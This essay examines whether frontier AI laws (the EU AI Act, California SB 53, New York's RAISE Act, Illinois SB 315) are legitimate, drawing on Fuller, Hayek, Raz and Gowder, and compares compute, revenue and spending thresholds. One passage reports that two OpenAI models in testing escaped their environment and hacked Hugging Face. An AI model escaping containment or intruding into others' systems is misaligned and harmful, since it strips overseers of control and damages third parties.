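# Legitimacy of AI governance regimes that treat frontier developers differently from everyone else

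## The rules written for frontier AI developers, and the standards for judging them

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, executive measures and voluntary schemes that apply to the companies building the most advanced AI models, and to few others. Almost no such rules existed before 2023. By the end of 2026, the European Union and three American states had enacted such laws, the US federal government had set up a voluntary review of new models, and most leading developers had published their own safety rules. Some of these measures also give the companies advantages that other firms lack. Lawmakers, companies and scholars disagree about when a government may treat a few firms differently from everyone else. That depends on whom the rules cover, the reasons for them, and whether officials and companies apply them as written.

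### Models, developers and compute

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a very broad body of data so that it can serve many purposes, from writing software to translating letters. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, reserves the word "frontier" for the most capable foundation models. A frontier developer is a company that trains them. Which models count as frontier changes quickly. The California study gave eight examples from March 2025. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a May 2026 memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, named seven, and no model appears on both lists.

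"Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers have looked for something officials can count. They have mostly settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which Sexton compares to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. The usual unit is the FLOP, one calculation on numbers with decimal places, and the totals are so large that laws write them as powers of ten.

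The American laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second, about the rated speed of a leading AI chip of 2023, would need more than 3,000 years to reach it. A hundred thousand such chips would take under twelve days at full speed, though in practice they would take much longer. A cluster of that size costs billions of dollars, which is why the threshold covers so few companies.

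AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of California's statute, contains the definitions that New York later came close to adopting. The statute defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

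The legal and ordinary senses of "frontier" can cover different models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 above 10^26 as of May 2026. None of the three is on Sexton's list from the same month, though the list does include Grok 4.3, from the same family. Outside estimates of compute are rough, and the true number of models above 10^26 may well be higher. Even so, a company could build one of the best models in the world and fall outside a law written for frontier models.

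### The main regimes

Six regimes matter most, and they differ a good deal in who can punish a breach.

| Regime | Whom it binds | What it requires | Who enforces it | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of models at or above 10^25 FLOP, or of models that the EU designates | Model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties from August 2025; enforcement powers from August 2026 |
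| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours, registration and fees for large developers | Attorney General and a new state office; up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
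| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with the main duties on large ones | Safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection, yearly independent audit | State authorities, through penalties | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| US federal review under Executive Order 14409 | Companies that volunteer | Government access to models before release | Nobody, on paper: taking part is voluntary | June 2026 |
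| Developers' own safety frameworks | The company that writes one | Whatever the company has promised, typically tests for dangerous capabilities and matching safeguards | The company itself, and state officials where a law makes the framework binding | 2023 onward |

The EU regime has the widest reach. It places light duties, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy, on everyone who offers a general-purpose model, and adds the four in the table for models with "systemic risk". Its compute threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the AI Office can also designate models below it as having systemic risk. The Act states the four duties broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out the details.

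California enacted SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same senator, in September 2024. SB 1047 would also have bound the operators of computing clusters and required developers to be able to shut their models down. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's client alert *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law mainly requires disclosure. It addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

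Every frontier developer in California must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The section on civil penalties covers only large developers, so it sets no fine for a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident.

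New York's statute borrows heavily from California's. The text on the New York State Senate website repeats, almost word for word, a California passage on how collective safety depends on developers taking due care. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, dates the final version to 27 March 2026 and notes marked departures from California's law, including a standing regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Large developers must register with the office and pay assessments that fund the oversight. The Senate text also requires their filings to include ownership details and three named contacts. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that the office had opened its registration portal and that the attorney general was hiring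 for a dedicated enforcement unit.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as substantially modelled on the other two. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent third-party safety audits of frontier developers. New York's legislature had passed a similar clause, but the clause was dropped after months of negotiation that NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes to heavy industry influence. In Illinois, both the audit and the framework duties begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

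*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's American Enterprise Institute (AEI) comparison of the three state laws, finds that they share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey thinks mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, gives a similar rationale for California's approach, in which the state lets companies design their own safeguards and then checks their claims, because they hold most of the expertise. Under both rationales, the regulated companies will write much of the content of the rules.

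The federal government has not gone as far. CSIS traces the government's interest to April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then considered requiring companies to prove new models safe before release, but the June order only set up a framework under which companies may give the government early access. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, also has evaluation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

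Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. In May 2024, twenty companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which CSIS ranks among the lightest of the nine schemes it compared. In California, a large developer that breaks its own published framework now violates state law.

### Fuller's eight principles

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, asked in *The Morality of Law* (1964) what it takes for a ruler's commands to amount to law at all. Fuller imagined a king named Rex who tries to reform a legal system and fails in eight ways. Each failure yields a principle:

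1. Generality: there are rules, so that officials do not settle every case ad hoc.
2. Publicity: people subject to the rules can find out what they require.
3. Prospectivity: the rules govern future conduct, with retroactive ones a rare exception.
4. Clarity: people can understand the rules.
5. Consistency: the rules do not contradict one another.
6. Possibility: the rules do not demand what people cannot do.
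7. Constancy: the rules do not change so often that nobody can plan by them.
8. Congruence: officials apply the rules as announced.

The state laws meet most of these standards with little trouble. They are published statutes that take effect months after signing. California's law is somewhat weaker on constancy because the state's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to change the law's definitions, though a scheduled review is easier to plan for than an unexpected one.

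The requirement of generality is harder to meet. A rule for developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue describes a class, but anyone in the industry could name its members. Fuller's own test requires little more than that rules exist, while other writers on the rule of law also require that a law's distinctions rest on reasons that can be offered to the people they affect. California's legislature gave as its reason that it wanted to track the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". In the same findings, it conceded that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk too, so its reason holds only while the most dangerous models come from large companies.

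Congruence matters because these regimes leave so much to discretion. In California, only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, and nothing requires the attorney general to treat similar violations alike. The federal review is voluntary on paper, so it matters whether officials treat companies as free to decline. Under safety frameworks, companies write rules that they must then follow. Fuller mainly had officials in mind, but the concern that conduct will not match the stated rule is the same. Publicity matters too, because outsiders cannot check whether officials follow a rule they cannot read.

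Fuller tied these principles to the duty to obey. He argued that a government assures citizens that the rules it expects them to follow are the rules it will apply to them. If officials thoroughly break that assurance, citizens lose their reason to obey. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that the eight principles describe effective rule-making and are compatible with great injustice. A frontier AI law could therefore be general and evenly enforced and still be unwise, or be issued by people with no authority to do so. But a regime that fails on generality or congruence is open to criticism on that ground, whatever its aims.

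### Two meanings of legitimacy

Writers on AI policy often confuse two senses of "legitimacy". In the first, a body is legitimate if it has a justified claim to obedience, which is a moral and political question that opinion polls can't settle. In the second, perceived legitimacy, a body is legitimate if people believe it has such a claim. The sociologist Max Weber studied perceived legitimacy in *Economy and Society* (1922), asking why people accept a system of rule as valid, whether from tradition, devotion to a leader or trust in legal procedure. The psychologist Tom Tyler made the idea measurable. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he used interviews with Chicago residents to argue that people comply largely because they think the authorities are entitled to obedience, and that this view depends heavily on whether they think the authorities' procedures are fair.

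Under the confidentiality rules in California's SB 53, the regime's perceived legitimacy can differ from its justified claim to obedience. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services publishes only an anonymised yearly summary. Suppose two large developers failed to report near-identical incidents on time, and the attorney general sued one but ignored the other out of political friendship. The public would see a regulator taking a company to court and might think better of the regime, even though its justified claim to obedience had weakened. An attorney general who treated every company alike could also face suspicion, because nobody outside could see that the treatment was equal. The legislature had a serious reason for the secrecy, since published reports might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. But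 the secrecy also makes public opinion a poor guide to how fairly the state enforces the law.

### Heavier burdens and special advantages

Different treatment can work against frontier developers or in their favor. Most of the rules in the table place heavier burdens on them. They must publish, report, register and, in Illinois, pay for auditors, while a software company of the same size that trains no frontier models does not have to do any of this. The companies that carry these burdens are the ones entitled to a reason, and the usual reason is that their models could cause harm on a scale that other products cannot.

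The advantages that frontier developers get from these rules receive less notice than the burdens, partly because both tend to be in the same statutes. SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a large developer answers to one California authority instead of possibly dozens. Frontier developers may also satisfy the state's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard, once the state designates one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a proposal in Congress by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan to suspend state AI laws for three years. One safety group faulted the proposal for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If such a suspension applied to the frontier laws, the few companies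 they cover would gain the most.

An advantage for frontier developers needs a different defence from a burden, because it must be justified to those who do not receive it: rival firms, local governments, and residents who might have wanted a stricter rule. These groups are also less likely to have lobbyists representing them. Some provisions both burden and benefit a developer. Filing an incident report takes work, but the report's exemption from the records law spares the developer the press coverage that a public filing would bring.

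## Generality: can a rule for a handful of companies be a general rule?

Legal philosophers disagree about whether a law can be general when, as with SB 53, lawmakers could name most of the large companies it would cover. On the least strict view, a law is general if it is a standing rule rather than a one-off command. On stricter views, generality depends on the reasons for the distinction the law draws, or on whether the people on each side accept that distinction.

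### What makes a law general

Fuller's requirement, that there be rules at all, is the easiest to meet. In *The Morality of Law*, he noted that some constitutions go further and forbid laws that name particular people. He thought the principle behind those bans was fairness, which he placed in the "external morality" of law, concerning the aims and content of laws, rather than in the "internal morality" made up of his own eight principles. He could even imagine a legal system for one named person, much like an employer's standing instructions to a single employee. He complained that earlier writers had reduced the internal morality to treating like cases alike, which he saw as one part of a much larger problem.

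Joseph Raz, an Israeli legal philosopher, was nearly as permissive in a 1977 essay on the rule of law. He accepted that no government could do without particular orders, such as a police officer's directions to drivers or an agency's decision to license one applicant. His condition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) quotes, was that "open and relatively stable general rules" should guide them. He also denied that the rule of law forbids systematic discrimination, which he regarded as a failure of justice instead. The encyclopedia entry, first written by Jeremy Waldron and given a major revision in June 2026, notes one old link between generality and fairness in constitutional law's hostility to bills of attainder, acts in which a legislature targets a single person or group.

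The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), set a much stricter standard for generality because he thought freedom depended on it. He argued that if lawmakers do not know whom a rule will affect, people who obey it are not submitting to the lawmakers' will. A true law should therefore not single out specific persons or groups. Hayek accepted that some rules must apply only to certain classes, such as the blind or people above a certain age. He thought such a distinction acceptable if people inside and outside the group equally recognize it as justified. Opinion need not be unanimous, but it should not depend on which side of the line a person is on. Majority support on both sides creates a strong presumption that the distinction serves everyone. If only insiders favor it, it is a privilege, and if only outsiders favor it, it is discrimination.

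Later in the book, Hayek admitted that a legislature can always refine an abstract category until it fits only one person, and that he knew of no entirely satisfactory test for telling which categories are compatible with equality before the law. As a further check, he suggested asking whether anyone can foresee how the law will affect particular people. In his view, equality of the law rules out "benefiting or harming known persons in a predictable manner".

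Other writers rely on the formula "treat like cases alike," which Fuller thought too narrow. Peter Westen, an American law professor, attacked it in "The Empty Idea of Equality" (1982). He argued that any two people are alike in some respects and different in others, so the formula gives no guidance until someone says which respects matter. That standard then determines which cases are alike and how to treat them, and the formula adds nothing.

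Paul Gowder, another American law professor, agrees that the formula is empty by itself and tries to supply the missing standard. In *The strong version of the rule of law*, a chapter of *The Rule of Law in the Real World* (2016), he compares a law that reserves the front seats of a bus for disabled people with one that sends black passengers to the back. Both sort people by a personal characteristic, and their wording alone doesn't show why only one is acceptable. Gowder argues that a distinction is general if public reasons can justify it, meaning reasons that one can offer to everyone affected, including those who lose out, as free and equal citizens.

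Gowder would look for such a reason by considering the law from the positions of a legislator who enacts it, a person who must obey it, and a member of the community in whose name it is made. The segregation law makes sense only if one assumes that black people are inferior, while the disabled-seating law makes sense without any such assumption. Gowder does not require legislators to have had the public reason in mind, as long as one is available. His test is therefore more lenient than it first appears, since a law passed out of spite could satisfy it if someone else could supply a good enough justification.

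### Four ways to write the same rule

Suppose that a state wants its own testers to examine powerful AI models before release. One invented company, Northgate, is well ahead of its rivals. The legislature could write the duty in four ways:

- Named company: Northgate must let state testers examine its models before release.
- Closed threshold: any company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations by the end of 2024 must let state testers examine its models before release. Only Northgate had done so.
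- Open threshold: any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must let state testers examine it before release.
- Universal ban: no one may release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations until state testers have examined it.

The four accounts give these results:

| Account | Named company | Closed threshold | Open threshold | Universal ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller | General, though perhaps unfair | General, though perhaps unfair | General | General |
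| Raz | Acceptable only as an order under a general rule | Acceptable only as an order under a general rule | General | General |
| Hayek | Not general | Not general | General if both sides accept the line, though its effects on known companies count against it | General in form, with the same doubt about known companies |
| Gowder | General only if the reason fits Northgate and nobody else | General only if a public reason explains the cut-off date | General if compute is a fair guide to danger | General if compute is a fair guide to danger |

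A simple ban on proper names would catch only the rule that mentions Northgate. Gowder attributes roughly this view to Rousseau and shows why it is unstable. If a legislature may not bar Thomas Wentworth from working as a lawyer, it should not be able to bar "the person who lives at 1640 Attainder Lane" on a certain date, when that person is Wentworth. Like the address, the closed threshold describes its target without naming it, and no other company can come under the rule, whatever it does. But if descriptions can be as bad as names, it is hard to find a purely formal reason to reject a description that fits one company and accept one that fits five, or five thousand.

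The open threshold differs because the companies it covers can change. A rival may cross it next year, and Northgate could avoid it by training smaller models. Nobody can know which companies it will bind in ten years, so it applies at least partly to the "yet unknown people" whom Hayek wanted equal laws to serve. SB 53 uses this kind of threshold, and its revenue threshold is also open because any company's revenue can grow past $500 million.

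A threshold that any company may cross in principle may still be closed to most in practice if crossing it costs billions of dollars. Hayek's check on foreseeable effects would therefore count against SB 53, since legislators knew which companies would have to publish frameworks in its first year. But the same check would count against many ordinary laws. Gowder objects that legislators always know whom a law covers under some description. If they required all redheads to join the army, they would know exactly whom they were conscripting, even without a list of names. Foreseeability is better treated as a warning sign than as proof that a law is unfair.

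The universal ban applies to everyone in the state, even people who will never train a model, but it requires the same thing of the same companies as the open threshold. Hayek noticed that a law need not name the class it affects if only members of that class could ever be in the situation it covers. Anatole France made the same point in an 1894 novel, which mocked the majestic equality of laws that forbid rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. A legislature could therefore usually pass a formal test of generality by rewording the law. This is a good reason to think that generality must depend on the grounds for a distinction if it is to mean more than Fuller's minimum.

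Raz's account is useful for the rule that names Northgate. Suppose a statute lets state testers call in any model that meets published criteria, and they order Northgate to submit its latest one. The order names a company, but it only applies a general rule, and Northgate can argue that its model does not meet the criteria. A statute about Northgate alone would give it no criteria to contest. It would also bypass the hearing before an impartial tribunal that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the procedural demands of the rule of law. Under Gowder's test, such a statute might be justified while only Northgate had a dangerous capability, but not once a rival caught up.

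### The double-standard argument

The complaint that frontier AI rules apply a double standard comes down to an argument with three premises:

1. A legitimate rule treats like cases alike.
2. Frontier developers and other AI developers are alike.
3. Frontier regimes treat frontier developers and other AI developers differently.
4. Therefore, frontier regimes are not legitimate.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Nobody disputes that the regimes treat the two groups differently, since that is their purpose. Few people would reject the principle that like cases should be treated alike. Raz might say that this principle belongs to justice and not to the rule of law, but an unjust rule would still have a legitimacy problem. The dispute is therefore almost entirely about whether the two groups are alike.

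That premise is ambiguous, as one would expect from Westen's objection. Frontier developers and smaller AI companies are alike in that they write software, hire from the same pool of engineers, and often compete for the same customers, but they differ in how much they spend on training and how much they earn. Nobody can tell which of these facts matters without knowing what a rule is for.

A rule requiring only frontier developers to keep customers' medical records secure would be a double standard, because a leak from a small company can hurt a patient just as badly. So would a rule against false advertising that applied only above 10^26 operations. SB 53 addresses catastrophes, so its generality depends on whether models above the threshold are much more likely to cause one than models below it. This is a factual question whose answer can change. If small companies could build equally dangerous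 models, the premise that the developers are alike would become true for SB 53's purposes, and the argument would succeed. Gowder accepts that a law can be general at one time and stop being general later.

The revenue threshold in SB 53 needs a separate defence. Suppose two companies train equally dangerous models, one with $400 million in annual revenue and the other with $600 million. Only the larger one must publish a safety framework and follow it. Because the danger is the same, the defence rests on the legislature's wish to spare smaller companies the burden. The larger company could reasonably accept that. The people whom the smaller company's model might harm have a stronger complaint, because they get less protection from an equal danger. A defender of the threshold would have to persuade them too, perhaps by arguing that few companies of that size will train such models.

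Gowder did not design his theory for corporations. Its clearest targets are laws that create castes, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is unlikely to end up in an inferior caste. But he also argues that people who benefit from a legal system should share its burdens on equal terms, unless they can offer others an acceptable reason for special treatment. This part of the theory applies quite naturally to companies, whether the special treatment helps or burdens them.

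There is also a precedent for treating the powerful differently without abandoning legal equality. The Victorian jurist A. V. Dicey held that officials and private citizens should be subject to the same ordinary law. According to the encyclopedia entry, however, officials often need extra powers to do their work and extra restrictions to keep them accountable. A defender of frontier AI laws could similarly argue that a company with an unusual capacity to cause harm should have unusual duties. The comparison gives less support to special advantages for these companies, because officials receive extra powers to act on the community's behalf, while an AI company mainly acts for its owners.

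### The case for general law instead of AI law

Some critics would avoid the problem by having no special AI statutes. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) defends the general law that already applies to everyone, including compensation for harm, contract, due process, and criminal penalties. "Fraud is still fraud," Dickinson writes, whatever technology the fraudster uses. He describes a pattern, from the printing press to elevators and video games, in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then pass laws against it.

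Dickinson argues that legislators cannot foresee how a fast-moving technology will develop, so their rules may become outdated before an agency can revise them. Dickinson also argues that large companies tend to shape technical rules because they have more reason than ordinary voters to lobby over them. The law can still change in response to technology, in Dickinson's view, but changes should be "rare, modest, and general".

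California's experience supports part of this. In July 2026, less than seven months after SB 53 took effect, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident did not trigger the law's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. Legislators had written the law for this technology with this sort of danger in mind, but it missed one of the first serious cases. Laws against breaking into computers are decades old and do not depend on how much computation went into training a model, though it is less clear who is responsible when a model does the hacking.

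But general law would not have required OpenAI to tell the state about the dangers of models still in testing. Courts can compensate victims who know they were injured and can trace the injury to someone, but they are much less useful for a risk that only the developer can see. The Hugging Face incident is therefore at least as strong a reason to extend SB 53's disclosure rules as to do without them.

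General law also relies heavily on the threat of having to pay for harm afterwards. The economist Steven Shavell explained in "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986) that this threat gives people too little incentive to be careful when they could cause more damage than they can pay for. The richest developers could pay for a $1 billion accident, but perhaps not for one that killed thousands of people.

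General wording does not remove the need to distinguish between companies either. Fuller described a legislator who wants to stop ruinous gambling but leave friendly games alone. The legislator can't find a formula that separates them, so he bans all gambling and trusts prosecutors to ignore the harmless kind. Fuller warned that wider use of this practice would be dangerous. A duty of reasonable care has a milder version of the problem. Courts would surely expect more testing from a company training a frontier model than from a student with a laptop, but each company would learn how much more only after someone sued it. A compute threshold may put the line in the wrong place, but everyone can see it beforehand. Dickinson counts biased enforcement among the dangers of technology-specific statutes, but vague general laws also leave officials plenty of room for it.

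One of Dickinson's examples supports thresholds. When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify their users' ages, Bluesky, a small platform, withdrew from the state, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply. Dickinson uses the case to show how technology laws entrench the biggest companies, but the burden was too much for these platforms partly because the law made no allowance for their size. An exemption for small firms, like the one in SB 53, is an obvious remedy. Large companies might lobby over the exemption too, but that is a separate problem.

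Dickinson's case is most persuasive for the AI problems his article examines in detail: defamatory output from language models, liability for AI systems, manipulative design, and deepfakes. These harms usually have identifiable victims, and courts have long dealt with similar harms. His case is weaker for a rare catastrophe that may have no precedent and cause more damage than any company could pay for.

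### Applying Hayek's test to SB 53

If some special rules are justified, we can apply Hayek's test to them by looking at what the affected companies have said. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, days before the legislature passed it, though it said it would prefer a federal standard. OpenAI opposed the bill. In an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, it asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed up to a comparable federal or European scheme. OpenAI was objecting to duplicate regulators, but Hayek's test concerns the distinction between large developers, which the law covers, and small ones, which it spares.

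OpenAI's position had changed by August 2026. After the Hugging Face hack, it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents, and strengthen cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Constantin calls OpenAI the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law. None of the changes she describes would extend the law to smaller companies.

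SB 53 does not look like discrimination in Hayek's sense, because one large developer supported the law before it passed and another now wants it to be stricter. It is also not simply a privilege that the companies want for themselves, because legislators elected by millions of people outside the industry approved it.

This evidence is weak, though. Two companies may not be a majority of those covered, and in such a small group one company changing its mind could reverse the result. Their motives are also hard to separate from their position. OpenAI made its request a few weeks after its models caused a public embarrassment, and a company that already monitors its models has a commercial interest in making its rivals pay for monitoring. Hayek wanted people's opinions of a distinction not to depend on which side of it they were on, but a company might support a rule because it can afford to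 comply.

The most informative opinions about a rule come from whichever side stands to lose by it. Almost everyone outside the frontier companies benefits, or at least loses nothing, when those companies must publish their safety plans, so public approval is weak evidence that the duty is fair to the companies, and their own acceptance is stronger evidence. The companies naturally welcome SB 53's ban on new city and county rules about catastrophic risk because it leaves them with fewer regulators, so Hayek's test of that ban would depend mainly on whether the cities and their residents accept it.

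## Where the line falls: compute, revenue and capability thresholds

SB 53 treats like cases alike only if models above its threshold are more dangerous than models below it, and no threshold sorts models by danger perfectly. American lawyers describe this kind of mismatch with two terms from Joseph Tussman and Jacobus tenBroek's "The Equal Protection of the Laws" (1949). A legal category is over-inclusive if it covers people who do not cause the problem the law addresses, and under-inclusive if it leaves out people who do. Most are both. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the philosopher Frederick Schauer gives the example of a restaurant that bans dogs because they disturb the customers. The ban keeps out quiet guide dogs and does nothing about noisy guests.

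Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for danger because it is easier to determine in advance. A developer can calculate it before training begins, and officials can check the figure against records of chips and electricity. Lawmakers also don't have to settle beforehand which abilities are dangerous. Experts disagree about that, and tests often reveal an ability only late in training. LawAI, a legal research institute, called compute thresholds "an excellent initial filter" in its comments on the draft of California's frontier AI study.

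The compute threshold is fairly arbitrary. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research singles out models trained with more than 10^26 operations as especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, picked the figure to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws need proxies, but they argue that this one was already failing a year after lawmakers took it up.

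### Four tests

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Regulators presume this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. In the same notice, it may argue that, exceptionally, its model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the full duties apply. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, on grounds such as the number of business users, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

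California's SB 53 combines a compute threshold of 10^26 operations with a $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. All revenue counts, including revenue unrelated to AI. The compute threshold applies to each model separately, so a large frontier developer must publish transparency reports for its models above 10^26 but not for its smaller ones, however capable they are.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, combines the same compute threshold with a spending test. A covered developer must have trained, or started training, a model using at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year.

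The two conditions currently cover nearly the same companies. On a chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second, 10^26 operations take about 28 million hours. If the chip rents for $2 an hour and does useful work 40% of the time, the computation costs about $140 million. These round assumptions suggest that few companies could reach 10^26 without passing the spending line in the same year. As chips get cheaper, the spending condition will start to exempt companies that the compute condition alone would cover. SB 1047's sponsors added a $100 million cost condition to the bill for this reason.

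Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate developers based on their spending rather than the properties of their models. Their sample statute covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and suggest that lawmakers might count only spending on compute.

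Nobody outside the industry can say exactly how many companies each test covers today, because developers seldom publish their compute. Rough answers are possible:

| Test | Condition | Likely reach |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model above 10^25 FLOP, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | The widest: Epoch AI had counted more than 30 such models by June 2025, so probably a dozen or more companies now |
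| SB 53, large developers | Model above 10^26, and over $500 million in revenue | A handful: outside estimates put OpenAI and xAI above the compute line, and other leading labs may be above it too |
| ARI | Model of at least 10^26, and at least $100 million a year on training | Probably the same handful |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Probably most of the five to ten American firms that they say build frontier systems, plus a few abroad |

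### Four developers

The tests give quite different answers for companies near the edges. Suppose that four invented developers all offer their models in both California and the EU:

- Halden is a rich lab with an efficient model. Its best model, the most capable of the four, took 6 × 10^25 operations. It has $4 billion in revenue and spends $3 billion a year on AI research and development, including $900 million on training.
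- Oriel is a lab in Asia that lets anyone download its models. Its best one took 4 × 10^25 operations and is a few months behind Halden's. It has $90 million in revenue and spends $300 million on research, including $80 million on training.
- Pennick is a start-up whose modest general-purpose model took 1.2 × 10^25 operations. It has $20 million in revenue and spends $50 million on research, including $20 million on training.
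- Castellan is a retail conglomerate with $80 billion in revenue. Fourteen months ago it trained a mediocre model, quite wastefully, with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It has since spent only $30 million on training and $200 million on AI research.

| Developer | EU AI Act | SB 53, large developers | ARI | Ball and Ramakrishnan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halden | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
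| Oriel | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Pennick | Covered, with a good chance of rebuttal | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Castellan | Covered, with a fair chance of rebuttal | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

SB 53 covers only Castellan, a retailer with a mediocre model. Halden has the most dangerous model but falls below both American compute thresholds because its engineers trained it efficiently. The EU test covers every developer, but a start-up has to prove that it is harmless. ARI's test covers none of them, although excluding Castellan is sensible.

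These cases are deliberately awkward. A company with a model trained using 3 × 10^26 operations, billions of dollars in revenue and a similarly large research budget would meet all four tests, as several real companies probably do. But growing evidence suggests that real labs can also look like Halden.

### Models or companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan's test covers Halden because it does not depend on how the lab built its model. They argue that it is better to regulate the company because much of the danger does not come from any single model. A lab might lose a valuable algorithm to a foreign spy, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models as a team, none of which would cross a compute threshold alone. It might also combine a highly autonomous model that lacks dangerous biological knowledge with a weaker model that has it.

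Those who favor regulating AI companies rather than individual models compare the companies with banks. American regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug does not change after it leaves the factory. They supervise banks as institutions because a failure inside the bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight. An AI company keeps changing its models after release, which makes it hard to say what counts as a new model. If the duties fall on the company, officials can ask for regular reports on everything it is building without having to settle that question.

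Setting thresholds by company rather than by model also helps in practice, because the companies at the frontier change less often than the models do, and a legislator without technical training can understand a research budget more easily than a training method.

A company test is easier to evade in one respect, because a developer could spread its spending across several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have tests for companies under common control, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. SB 53 deals with the problem by counting affiliates' revenue.

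Oriel poses a bigger difficulty for Ball and Ramakrishnan. If labs with modest budgets can build models that help people make biological weapons, a law that covers only big spenders will not reach them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer. They suggest a separate company-based regime if there are only a few such labs, and heavy investment in defenses if there are many. Even then, they argue, the largest developers would need their own rules, because new kinds of danger would probably appear at those companies first.

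A law could also mix the two approaches. It could apply to any company that has trained a model above 10^26 operations, as SB 53 does, and then regulate all of the company's conduct, including its smaller models. Such a law would still miss Halden, but it would cover the efficient models of developers that also have one very large model.

### How a compute line goes out of date

Engineers keep getting the same ability from less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* attributes these gains, often called algorithmic progress, to better data as well as better algorithms. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years, matching a model trained today with 10^26 operations will take 10^26 / g^t operations.

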